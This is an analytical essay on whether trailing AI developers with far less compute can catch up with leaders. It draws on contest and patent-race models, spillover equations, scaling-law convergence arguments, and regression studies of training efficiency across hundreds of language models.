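Developer 1 has a productivity of 1 in the first capability and 1/4 in the second, and developer 2 has the reverse. Each unit of investment costs 1/18. In equilibrium, each developer invests one unit in its stronger capability and nothing in the other. For developer 1, a small additional investment in its stronger capability would return 1/18 per unit, which equals the cost, while a first small investment in its weaker one would return only 1/36 per unit. Each developer therefore wins two thirds of the comparisons in its stronger capability.

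The developers in this example are mirror images, so neither has more compute. Doubling developer 2's cost per unit adds a gap. Developer 2 then invests only 0.12 units, about an eighth as much as developer 1, and still wins 53% of the comparisons in its field. If its costs were more than 2.25 times developer 1's, it would invest nothing. Its lead also depends on developer 1 staying out of that field, and developer 1 would start investing there if its own productivity in the field rose above about 45% of developer 2's. A follower with better methods for one capability can keep a lead with much less spending, but only while the leader can't copy those methods.

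Developers that use different methods can still have similar strengths. In another of the paper's examples, two developers with very different production functions invest in different things but end up with almost identical capability profiles, because both approaches mainly improve the more heavily weighted capability. One developer trails slightly in both capabilities. The paper also includes propositions about catching up over time, and leaderboard data in which developers keep some distinct strengths.

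### Fields that depend on each other

Spending on different capabilities overlaps through the shared base, and also because training for one task can improve performance on a related one. In the square-root illustration, the leader has 5 units left after building its base. If 1% of what it spends on other areas also improves the follower's chosen area, the leader gains 0.05 units there, enough to match the follower without deliberately trying. A follower is therefore safer in an area unlike those the leader is investing in.

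Some capabilities also require many skills at once. Paarporn and Marden analyse a variant of Blotto in which one player must win every field and the other needs to win only one. The first player does as well as it would in an ordinary contest with its rival's budget multiplied by the number of fields. Suppose a follower must beat the leader in five separate skills to lead in long software projects. If the leader has ten times the follower's budget, the follower does as well as it would in an ordinary contest against a leader with fifty times its budget, and its chance of success is one in 100.

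The same result favours a follower that needs to lead in only one field, no matter which. With 20 fields and a tenth of the leader's budget, it succeeds 75% of the time, even if the leader's only aim is to stop it. In this variant, each side has to keep to its budget only on average, so the exact figures would differ under fixed budgets. A small developer could quite plausibly lead in some area while having almost no chance of leading in a capability that combines many others.

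### A leader that responds

Developers release models one after another rather than choosing once and simultaneously, so a leader can see where it has fallen behind. Under the simple budget condition, it can retake an area on which a follower spent 0.4 units by spending slightly more than that, or about 4% of its own budget. In the square-root illustration, it needs only 0.5%. The shared base makes it hard for the follower to win a lead and also reduces the compute the leader needs to take it back.

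Formal models of sequential choice suggest that a smaller developer would do better to keep its choice of area secret until release. Paarporn and Marden report that resources committed in public are worth less than the same resources held back, because the opponent can plan around them. A weaker player whose resources are all committed in public wins nothing against a rival with a larger budget. *When showing your hand pays off* (2020) proves that in a contest between two players, the weaker one never gains by committing part of its budget to a field in advance. After release, the smaller developer's lead lasts about as long as the larger developer takes to notice, train and release a better model, unless the smaller one keeps improving too.

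A leader may still decide not to respond. Moving even 0.5% of its compute means giving up something else, and the area may not be worth it. *Judo Economics* (Gelman and Salop, 1983) models a similar decision in price competition and finds that an established firm will tolerate a new competitor that keeps its capacity small enough. Suppose the established firm earns $10 from each of 100 customers, and an entrant undercuts it by $2. Matching the lower price for everyone costs $200. If the entrant can serve only five customers, losing them costs $50, which is less than matching would. If it can serve 30, the loss is $300, and the established firm does better to match the price.

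A leader might likewise tolerate a developer that has too few chips to serve many users. Releasing open weights would weaken that protection, since other companies could then run the model for as many customers as they liked. The comparison with prices is also imperfect, because a leader can improve its coding model without lowering its prices for everyone, so responding may cost it less than a price war would. And if the area turns out to be valuable, the leader loses its reason to tolerate the smaller developer. A smaller developer's lead is therefore most likely to last in areas that stay minor for the leader, or where the smaller developer has methods that the leader can't easily copy.

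A leader with several rivals must also divide its budget among them. If ten followers each have a tenth of the leader's budget and split 20 fields so that each contests two, the leader can only match each follower's spending. Under Paarporn and Marden's formula, the followers together win half of the fields, though each wins only one on average. A win by some small developer is therefore to be expected, and it is little evidence of how any particular one will do.

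*When showing your hand pays off* finds that when a leader faces two followers, one of them can sometimes gain by announcing a commitment, because the leader then shifts resources towards the other. Paarporn and Marden describe cases in which one follower gives part of its budget to another and both do better because the gift draws the leader away from the giver's fields, though simply discarding resources never helps.

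## Models of whether a trailing developer catches up

### From a compute ratio to a delay

Suppose everyone's compute doubles every six months and the leader has ten times as much as the follower. Ten times is about 3.3 doublings, so the follower has as much compute today as the leader had about 20 months ago (3.3 × 6). If the follower alone finds a method that makes its compute three times as productive, the leader's advantage in effective compute falls to about 3.3 times, which is 1.7 doublings, or a delay of about 10 months.

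This calculation assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that both developers divide their compute the same way, and that the leader never learns the follower's method. It also leaves out spillovers, which are knowledge the follower gains without doing all the research itself.

Shared progress in algorithms also shortens the delay. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that better algorithms multiply everyone's effective compute by 2.8 a year. If compute also doubles every six months, effective compute grows elevenfold a year instead of fourfold, and the two delays drop to about 11 and 6 months, although neither ratio changes.

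A one-time efficiency gain shortens the follower's delay only once. Faster growth in the follower's compute would eventually close the gap, but slowly. If the follower's compute doubled every five months and the leader's every six, a tenfold gap would take about eight years to disappear.

### Convergence under a fixed objective

Gundlach and colleagues make a case for convergence even when the follower never increases its spending. Their follower spends $1,000 on a training run, year after year. The leader starts with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 each year. Both benefit from hardware that gets 1.4 times better per dollar each year, and from the 2.8-fold improvement in algorithms. Each model's error follows a scaling law like the one described earlier, with C now standing for effective training compute:

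L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The follower's effective compute grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.9 a year and the leader's by a factor of 14, so after t years the gap in error is proportional to

3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)

Both terms shrink towards zero. The gap grows at first, peaks after a little over three years and then narrows. After ten years, the leader is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the follower, but the gap is less than half its peak. By then the leader has little removable error left, while shared progress keeps improving the follower's model. The timing is sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes after about a decade.

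However, the follower's lag in time grows by nearly six months every year at these growth rates. After ten years, its model is only as good as the leader's was after a little over five.

The argument also assumes a fixed objective, with both developers training their models to predict text from the same distribution. The models become more alike as they approach the limit of what they can learn from that text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the result holds for reinforcement learning and for training data that models produce themselves, because a leader can use these to teach skills that human text doesn't contain. Average error can also hide important differences. Arithmetic makes up a tiny part of most text, so a model could learn it with hardly any change in its average error.

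### How the choice of measure changes the answer

All three went on to work with others at MIT on a more general version. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, call a measure of performance "meek" if the gap between two developers eventually vanishes even though one's compute grows at a faster exponential rate. If P(C) is the score that a developer gets with compute C, this means that for any growth factors b > a > 1,

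P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀) → 0 as t increases

They call any other measure "mighty", provided that more compute never lowers the score. They prove that every measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. A measure with no upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C (the proof also requires its growth to be reasonably regular). log log C grows so slowly that going from 10^24 operations to 10^48 adds only 0.7 to it, using natural logarithms.

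The same pair of models can converge on one measure and diverge on another. If a leader has ten times the follower's compute, and the chance of an error at each step of a task is proportional to C^(−0.155), the leader's error rate is always 30% lower. The table compares the two developers at an early date and again after both have multiplied their effective compute by about three million.

| | Follower | Leader | Difference |
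|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step, early | 10% | 7% | 3 points |
| Longest task with an even chance of success, early | 6.6 steps | 9.6 steps | 3 steps |
| Error rate per step, later | 1% | 0.7% | 0.3 points |
| Longest task with an even chance of success, later | 69 steps | 99 steps | 30 steps |

The follower has almost caught up on a test that scores single steps, but the absolute gap in the length of tasks the two developers' models can complete is ten times wider than before. The leader has had ten times the follower's compute throughout. If both developers' effective compute grew at the same steady rate, the follower is also still the same number of months behind.

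Which measure matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues contrast a programmer who checks an AI agent's work every few hours with one who wants to hand over the longest possible task. The first will eventually see little difference between a cheap model and the best one, but the second will keep noticing it. This has already happened in chess, where a program running on any cheap phone can beat the world champion. A stronger program is no more useful against people, though it still beats weaker programs.

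Convergence in this sense brings a follower close to the leader but never puts it ahead, so a leader with a tiny advantage can keep winning contracts that go to the top-ranked model. Convergence takes longer if leaders keep most of their improvements secret, and the argument fails if no progress is shared. Even on a meek measure, the gap usually widens before it narrows, so a gap that grows for a few years would not refute the theory.

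### Efficiency gains that help both sides

Falling training costs don't necessarily help trailing developers catch up, because leading developers benefit too. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard collection of images cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of such gains: an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, where each developer gets more performance from its existing budget. The distinction comes from earlier work on data, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

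The access effect lets a follower build what only the leader could build before, while the performance effect lets the leader advance further. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect the developers with the most compute to reach most new capabilities first, and smaller companies to specialize where the leaders compete less.

The performance effect weakens when a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute adds almost nothing, and trailing developers can catch up. Ceilings can also be practical, as with a voice control system that needs to understand only twenty commands and gains nothing from a larger vocabulary.

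Unequal access to the gains usually favors the leader. Large developers can hire more researchers, keep new algorithms secret and design their own chips. Pilz and colleagues think the leader is more likely than the follower to have exclusive gains, unlike in the calculation at the start of this section, where only the follower had a threefold gain.

### A follower that also learns from the leader

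Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that does its own research and also picks up knowledge from the leader. The paper is about agreements to pause AI development, but its equation applies to any race. If F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, the follower's progress per month is

own research + δ × (F − F_B)

where δ is the share of the gap that spillovers close each month. The pace of research depends on research capacity, which is research compute raised to a power called the research elasticity. Gan sets the elasticity at one half, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. Compute doubles every six months, and research capacity therefore doubles every twelve.

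Without spillovers, a follower that wants to stay six months behind has to match the pace the leader had six months ago. The leader's research capacity at that time was 2^(−6/12) = 0.71 of what it is today. Capacity is the square root of compute, so the follower needs half the leader's compute (0.71² = 0.5).

The same reasoning gives a lag of 20 months for a tenfold compute gap, as in the simple delay calculation. The elasticity doesn't affect this result. With an elasticity of one half, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has about a third of the leader's research capacity rather than a tenth, but capacity also grows more slowly, and the two effects cancel.

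A developer that has a tenth of the leader's compute but is only six months behind must therefore have some other advantage. In Gan's baseline that advantage is spillovers, which provide 81% of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research produces as much progress as 1.7% of the leader's compute would. Gan derived these numbers from two assumptions by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. The assumptions are that the follower is about six months behind and that it would need about twelve months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Catching up takes longer than the original lag because the follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

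A simplified version of the equation, in which better models don't speed up research, gives the lag at which a follower eventually settles:

lag = (1/γ) × ln[(γ + δ) / (κγ + δ)]

Here γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, about 0.058, and κ is the follower's research capacity as a fraction of the leader's. The table shows the result for several spillover rates.

| Share of the gap that spillovers close each month | Lag with a 10-fold compute gap | Lag with a 50-fold compute gap |
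|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 34 months |
| 5% | 8 months | 11 months |
| 10% | 5 months | 6.5 months |
| 20% | 3 months | 4 months |

Spillovers shorten the lag and make it depend less on compute. Without them, a follower with a fiftieth of the leader's compute is 14 months further behind than one with a tenth. If spillovers close 10% of the gap each month, that difference falls to a month and a half. A follower can therefore be only a few months behind with far less compute than the leader, so a short lag alone is weak evidence of how efficient the follower's own research is.

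Spillovers can't bring the lag to zero, because a follower that has caught up has nothing more to learn from the leader. Gan proves that, at constant speeds, the follower overtakes the leader only if its own research is faster. In the baseline, the leader could cut research from 50% to about 0.9% of its compute and stay ahead.

### When competition closes the gaps

Raman and colleagues look for conditions under which competition itself would close the gaps. They extend their leaderboard model over time, so that each developer's investments accumulate and each one chooses its next investment to win as many comparisons as it can in the current period. For every developer and capability, they take the gap to the best developer and the improvement over the next period. Their catch-up condition is that, from some date on,

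Σ (gap × improvement) ≥ β × Σ gap²

where the sums run over all developers and capabilities and β is a fixed positive number. Developers can meet this condition only if they improve most where they are furthest behind. If the returns to further investment also fall towards zero as investments accumulate, every gap eventually disappears.

Whether a follower catches up depends largely on the second requirement. If a follower gains 20% of its gap each period while the leader gains one point, the follower settles five points behind, because at that distance it also gains one point per period. It draws level only if the leader's gains fade to zero. The follower catches up fully in Raman and colleagues' model because returns fade to zero, but it stays behind in Gan's model because the leader keeps advancing.

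They also show when developers would choose to improve this quickly. Under their conditions, a trailing developer closes at least a share

β = pμ / (M + pμ)

of its gap each period. Here p is a minimum value for how much a small improvement raises a developer's win rate, μ reflects how productive the trailing developer's investment still is compared with the size of its gap, and M limits how steeply the cost of extra investment rises. If pμ is 1 and M is 4, β is 20%. If M is 9, it is only 10%. A company that has to pay more and more for each additional chip would presumably be closer to the second case.

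These are sufficient conditions, and Raman and colleagues don't expect competition to guarantee convergence. The condition on μ is the doubtful one for a developer short of compute, because it rules out being far behind while gaining little from further investment. That could easily happen if the only way to improve were to train a much larger model.

### When a follower gives up

A follower that expects to lose may stop investing altogether. Economists study this decision using patent races, in which only the first firm to make a discovery wins the prize. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) considers two equally capable firms, one of which starts slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with its experience, and the prize would cover one firm's research costs but not both firms'. In this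 case the later firm drops out at once, however small the other's head start, even if it would have had almost an even chance of winning.

In this model, research loses money at first and is worth continuing against a rival only once a firm has enough experience. The firm with the head start reaches that point first and then has no reason to quit. The rival can foresee this, so it knows it would eventually abandon any research it paid for.

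The follower has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In the first, research has two stages, and the follower may get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. The former leader may then drop out instead.

In the second, firms see each other's progress only after a delay. Each period a firm can take one step, or two at more than twice the cost, without knowing what its rival is doing. A follower two or more steps behind quits, but one a single step behind may gamble. For example, suppose the prize is worth 10, one step costs 1, two steps cost 3, and the leader is one step from the finish. In equilibrium the leader takes two steps 40% of the time, and the follower tries to catch up 40% of the time. They finish level in 24% of races, and the follower wins half of those. The shorter the delay, the closer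 a follower has to be for the gamble to be worthwhile.

AI development only partly resembles the patent race. The second-best model still earns revenue, so a company can have good reason to continue even with no hope of leading. But research has stages, and developers can hide unreleased work, so leapfrogging is possible. A new training method could work like a first-stage discovery if experience with the old method became much less valuable. However, the firms in the patent race have equal resources, whereas an AI leader with ten times the compute could often recover after being overtaken. A follower might also leave the general race and stay in a narrower one where it is nearly level.

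### Models that speed up their owner's research

A lead can also reinforce itself, because better models help with AI research. Gan assumes that research with a given amount of compute becomes ten times as fast as models progress from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the baseline scenario, the leader closes this gap in capability in 18 months, covering the second half in the last three. A follower that stays six months behind trails by 10% of the gap when the leader is six months in, and by 71% when the leader finishes.

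Extra compute saves relatively little time in this model. In a companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan calculates that halving the share of compute spent on research delays the second milestone only from 18 to 22 months. By the same formula, a developer that started level but had a tenth of the research compute would take 33 months without spillovers. The delays are this short because compute keeps growing in the meantime and the pace of research depends only on the square root of compute.

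Whether the feedback makes progress accelerate depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a condition for acceleration through better software alone, which amounts to

r = λ × m / β > 1

In this formula, m is how strongly better technology raises research capacity. The slower of two rates determines m: the growth of effective compute, or the speed at which AI takes over research tasks that only humans could do. λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β (unrelated to the catch-up rate in Raman and colleagues' model) measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology improves.

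If λ × m is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5, and technology grows 15% faster each time its level doubles. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.75, and each doubling slows growth by 13%. The same threshold matters for catch-up. Suppose two developers have equal compute and learn nothing from each other, and the leader's technology is twice as advanced. If r is 1.5, the leader improves 15% faster and the ratio between their technology levels widens. If r is 0.75, the follower improves faster and the ratio narrows.

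Historical data suggest that r could be above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. These estimates are for the period after AI has taken over all of the research, and they rest on limited data.

They also leave open whether a shortage of compute for experiments would stop the acceleration. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well research labor can replace compute, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline, the two are strong substitutes, so compute need not hold progress back. But if progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs, compute may remain the bottleneck even after AI takes over the research labor.

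A follower with few chips gains little whether or not AI research requires large experiments. If it does, the leader's research accelerates less, but the follower can run even fewer of those experiments. If it doesn't, AI researchers still need chips to run on, and a leader with ten times the inference compute can run ten times as many. Duplicated work reduces the value of the extra researchers, but the leader's AI researchers are also better models. The follower gains most when the leader sells access to its strongest models instead of keeping them for internal use, because those models can then speed up research at both companies.

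## Statistical studies of compute, efficiency and performance

Outsiders can estimate how efficiently each developer uses its compute if they have data on enough models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their training compute as others, but they also attributed 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. These results seem to conflict, and how they fit together matters a lot for a developer with few chips.

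### The regression

Each model in the data has a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as law and physics, and an estimate of its training compute. The estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. Mertens and colleagues then fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + residual

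where y is the model's score after a correction for guessing, and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term measures progress that all developers share, the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, and the residual is whatever is peculiar to one model.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. That would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 69%, or from 80% to 90%.

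Dividing any other effect by β (0.79) converts it into orders of magnitude of compute. The newest models have a period effect of 0.69, so a developer in the first year of the data would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to match a model from the last nine months. The estimate for the middle period, which ended in June 2024, is already as high as the one for the last period, so progress was not steady.

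The developer effects are relative to a group of small developers. DeepSeek is an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as that group, and Microsoft and Nvidia are about 60 times as efficient. Models from the same developer also differ widely. After adjusting for period and compute, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, developer effects explain 14%, and 47% is specific to individual models. Compute matters much more at the frontier. The top score rose from 30% in the first period (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 85% in the last (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). Mertens and colleagues break down this improvement as follows.

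| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer efficiency | +0.3 |
| Model-specific factors | −1.3 |
| Total (components are rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone would have produced a larger gain than the actual one, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. The figure of 80 to 90% comes from breaking down each model's score separately, with compute accounting for 77% of Llama 2's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

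### How compute can decide the top

By these estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B. Even a 61-fold efficiency advantage is small compared with that difference. A model trained with 10^22 operations at 41 times the usual efficiency performs like an ordinary model trained with 4 × 10^23 operations, and still far worse than one trained with 10^25.

The largest efficiency gains also appear in small models. In early 2023, Google's Flan UL2 scored about 15% using 10^23.1 operations. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later reached the same score with a fiftieth as many operations. Shared progress and developer efficiency contributed about equally to this reduction.

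Converted into compute, the big US developers' effects are within a factor of three of one another: about 5 for Meta, 6 for Google, 9 for Anthropic, 10 for OpenAI and 13 for xAI. The figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are so uncertain that they are not statistically different from the small developers' average. The 61-fold spread is therefore not evidence that any leading company has secret techniques that give it a 61-fold advantage over its main rivals.

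A follower, however, competes with models released at about the same time as its own, by developers that may have ten times its compute. Its situation is therefore different from the 5,000-fold difference between a model from 2023 and one from 2025. A tenfold gap corresponds to 0.79 in log-odds. The 41-fold spread among models from the same developer corresponds to 1.27, so one unusually good model could make up for a tenfold gap.

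If a leader and a follower are equally efficient on average, and model-specific factors vary as much as Mertens and colleagues found, a single model from the follower would beat a single model from the leader 13% of the time with a tenfold compute gap and 3% with a fiftyfold gap. This assumes that the model-specific factors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. These odds are probably too generous to the follower, since part of the measured spread is error in the compute estimates, and a leader can train several models and put forward the best. Still, compute matters much less when comparing two rivals than when comparing models from 2023 and 2025.

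### Mathematics as a test of targeting

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with 785 models on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. Compute is still the largest factor at the top, with a share of about 75%. Shared progress rises from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the spread between models widens from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers deliberately targeted mathematics. With this wider spread, the follower in the example above would win 21% of comparisons with a tenfold gap and 9% with a fiftyfold gap.

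The spread alone is weak evidence of intent. Log-odds exaggerate differences between very low scores. Going from 1% to 3% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 75%, and many early models could solve hardly any of these problems. A developer that ignored mathematics would also widen the spread as much as one that focused on it.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It uses thousands of mostly open-weight models released up to March 2026 to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. The best score is defined as the 98th percentile, to limit the effect of outliers. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, this attainable score hardly changed from one period to the next, but in mathematics it kept rising. By the end of the period studied,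 the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach about 94% on MATH Level 5, but only 52% on MMLU-Pro.

Post-training seems to account for much of the difference. Before post-training, models already scored close to the best attainable on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics. A developer short of pre-training compute therefore has more to gain from targeted work in mathematics than in subjects that depend on broad knowledge.

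A model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Training 13 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 operations, more than Llama 2 70B needed. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the newest models, the gains in mathematics came mainly from those with the most compute. High scores could also come from test questions leaking into the training data. The researchers checked for this on a newer mathematics test and found no clear sign of it, but could not rule out a modest effect.

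Large models keep a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro, so the main result probably makes compute look more important than a broader set of tests would. Neither benchmark covers long tasks such as building software or attacking a network.

### What developer efficiency includes

DeepSeek ranks as the least efficient of the ten major developers in the regression, although it is famous for cheap training. The compute formula is the likely reason. Mertens and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 operations, while Epoch AI's estimate for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, is about a sixteenth of that. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only part of the network, using 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 10^25.8 operations if it counts all the parameters, but only about 3 × 10^24 if it counts just those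 in use.

This error undermines one of the paper's main robustness checks. GPT-4.5's compute is an estimate by LifeArchitect.ai, a website that tracks AI models, so Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without any models whose compute figures came from that site. V3 then became the best model in the last period, with a score of 73%. Compute still appeared to be the main reason for the improvement since Llama 2, because V3 seemed to have used 80 times as much compute as Llama 2. It actually used about four times as much, which explains roughly a quarter of the improvement at the estimated β. A proper correction would recalculate compute for every mixture-of-experts model and estimate β again, but as it stands this check gives little support to the claim that compute dominates.

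The result for GPT-4.5 is more robust. Even if LifeArchitect.ai's figure were ten times too high, compute would still account for 2.1 of the 2.5 points of improvement. However, this breakdown compares only two models. The sample of 809 is also less varied than it sounds, because most entries are adapted versions of about 200 base models.

The regression also leaves out the compute used for experiments, so a company that found a better training recipe through compute-heavy experiments simply appears more efficient. This makes efficiency look more like a substitute for compute than it is.

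Distillation has a similar effect, because the compute used for the larger model isn't counted in the smaller model's total. Mertens and colleagues include such teacher models among the possible sources of a developer's advantage. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites Phi, Microsoft's family of small models, as an example of what synthetic training data can achieve. Larger models often produce such data, so some of Microsoft's 60-fold efficiency may come from compute used for other models.

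### After March 2025

The data end just as developers were changing how they trained their best models. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data don't include the compute these models use while reasoning. With those ten included, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier, but less dominant.

Most frontier models are now reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the early ones improved performance on some science and mathematics benchmarks by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI was able to use a smaller final training run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it did more post-training on a smaller model. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in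 training compute, and thought better data was the most likely reason.

This is only partly encouraging for followers, because the regression can't show whether a company with a tenth of OpenAI's experiment budget could have made the same progress.

### What it costs to find a better method

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines more directly how much compute such research uses. It covers 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett went to the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in the paper's experiments, and recorded the combined speed of the chips they ran on.

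The amount of compute used varies enormously. Developing the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Developing a method for training models to predict several tokens at once took nearly 4 × 10^23, about half as much as training Llama 2 70B. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations, mostly because they speed up a calculation without changing its result. Even so, researchers tested one of these nine on the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

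Barnett then asked which of these innovations would have been possible under strict compute limits. About half would have required no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half would also have been possible under a separate limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

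DeepSeek's estimated fleet is more than 10,000 times larger than the eight-chip limit. The number of operations required is rising by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the hardware required by about 2.1. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need 10^24 operations and 1,000 H100s. DeepSeek could meet that requirement too, but most universities could not.

These totals probably leave out most of the cost of research, given how much MiniMax and Z.ai spend on experiments. Barnett counts only published experiments, so the totals omit failed ideas and many of the later tests that show whether a method still works in a large model. The study also excludes post-training and anything that closed laboratories did not publish.

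Half of the innovations may also not account for half of the benefit, since the count gives a minor speed-up the same weight as the Transformer. All 36 innovations are public, so a leader can adopt them too.

### Methods that help large training runs more

Most estimates of efficiency assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption in its main analysis and leaves a direct test to later work. Mertens and colleagues tested the assumption by letting β change over time. Their estimate of β rose from 0.64 to 0.80, which is consistent with newer methods helping large runs more, but the uncertainty is too large to rule out no change.

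Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead used experiments to look for the sources of a 22,000-fold gain in language-model training efficiency that an earlier study had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed individual innovations from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch to the Transformer, they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

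They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. Extrapolating this trend to a typical large training run in 2023, they estimate that an LSTM would need 352 times as much.

The other major change was the Chinchilla scaling rule of 2022, from which developers learned that they had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. It contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. All the factors multiply to about 3,360, and the two major changes, both scale-dependent, account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

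In a run of 10^16 operations, the total gain is only about 20-fold. Between that scale and the 2023 runs, the gain a little more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore got less than half the efficiency gain from the same inventions. A tenfold compute gap now produces a larger difference in performance, because performance improves faster with compute under Transformers than it did under the old design. The compute gap itself is still tenfold, because both developers now use Transformers.

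Such innovations can be hard to recognize in small experiments, where their advantage is still modest. Barnett's figures show that, of the two largest, the Transformer would have met both strict limits, while the Chinchilla research took about 10^23 operations, far over the GPT-2 limit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that larger experiments make this kind of innovation easier to spot, because even a clumsy version clearly beats the old method.

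The extrapolation is the study's weak point because none of the models in the experiments had more than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that such projections reach about five orders of magnitude beyond the tests. A small error in the LSTM's rate of improvement would change the result a lot. Gundlach and colleagues may also have understated some effects of scale. They assume that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two studies that estimate gains of 7-fold and 20-fold in larger runs, increasing with compute.

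Better data may be easier for small developers to exploit, since anyone can download public collections of text. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined public training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. In runs of up to 10^19 operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient.

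Patel and Han warn that filtering data may help less in larger runs, because a big model can learn from a huge amount of mediocre text, while a small one needs carefully selected text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering eventually does harm. If that holds generally, some of the improvements easiest for a small developer to obtain help small models most. That would fit the regression, where efficiency is greatest well below the frontier.

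The pattern might not be permanent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may have concentrated on methods for large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had been fixed, they might have put the same effort into improving smaller runs. Barnett likewise expects scarce compute to change which innovations researchers look for. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for its V3 model, although this count may overstate its contribution because companies tend to cite their own work.

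## Tests of copying and distillation

A developer that lacks the compute to search for better methods can use the ones a richer developer finds. Epoch AI's essay on developers short of compute lists three ways for them to get more out of their chips: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, reproducing the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

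### Inventing faster

Poorer developers do have some advantages here. Scarce chips push them to look for savings, and a failed gamble costs less in a small training run than in a large one. DeepSeek developed MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of the text it has read, and GRPO, a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the analyst Brendan Burke says Chinese developers have also found ways to make attention, the step in which a model relates each piece of text to all the others, about ten times cheaper.

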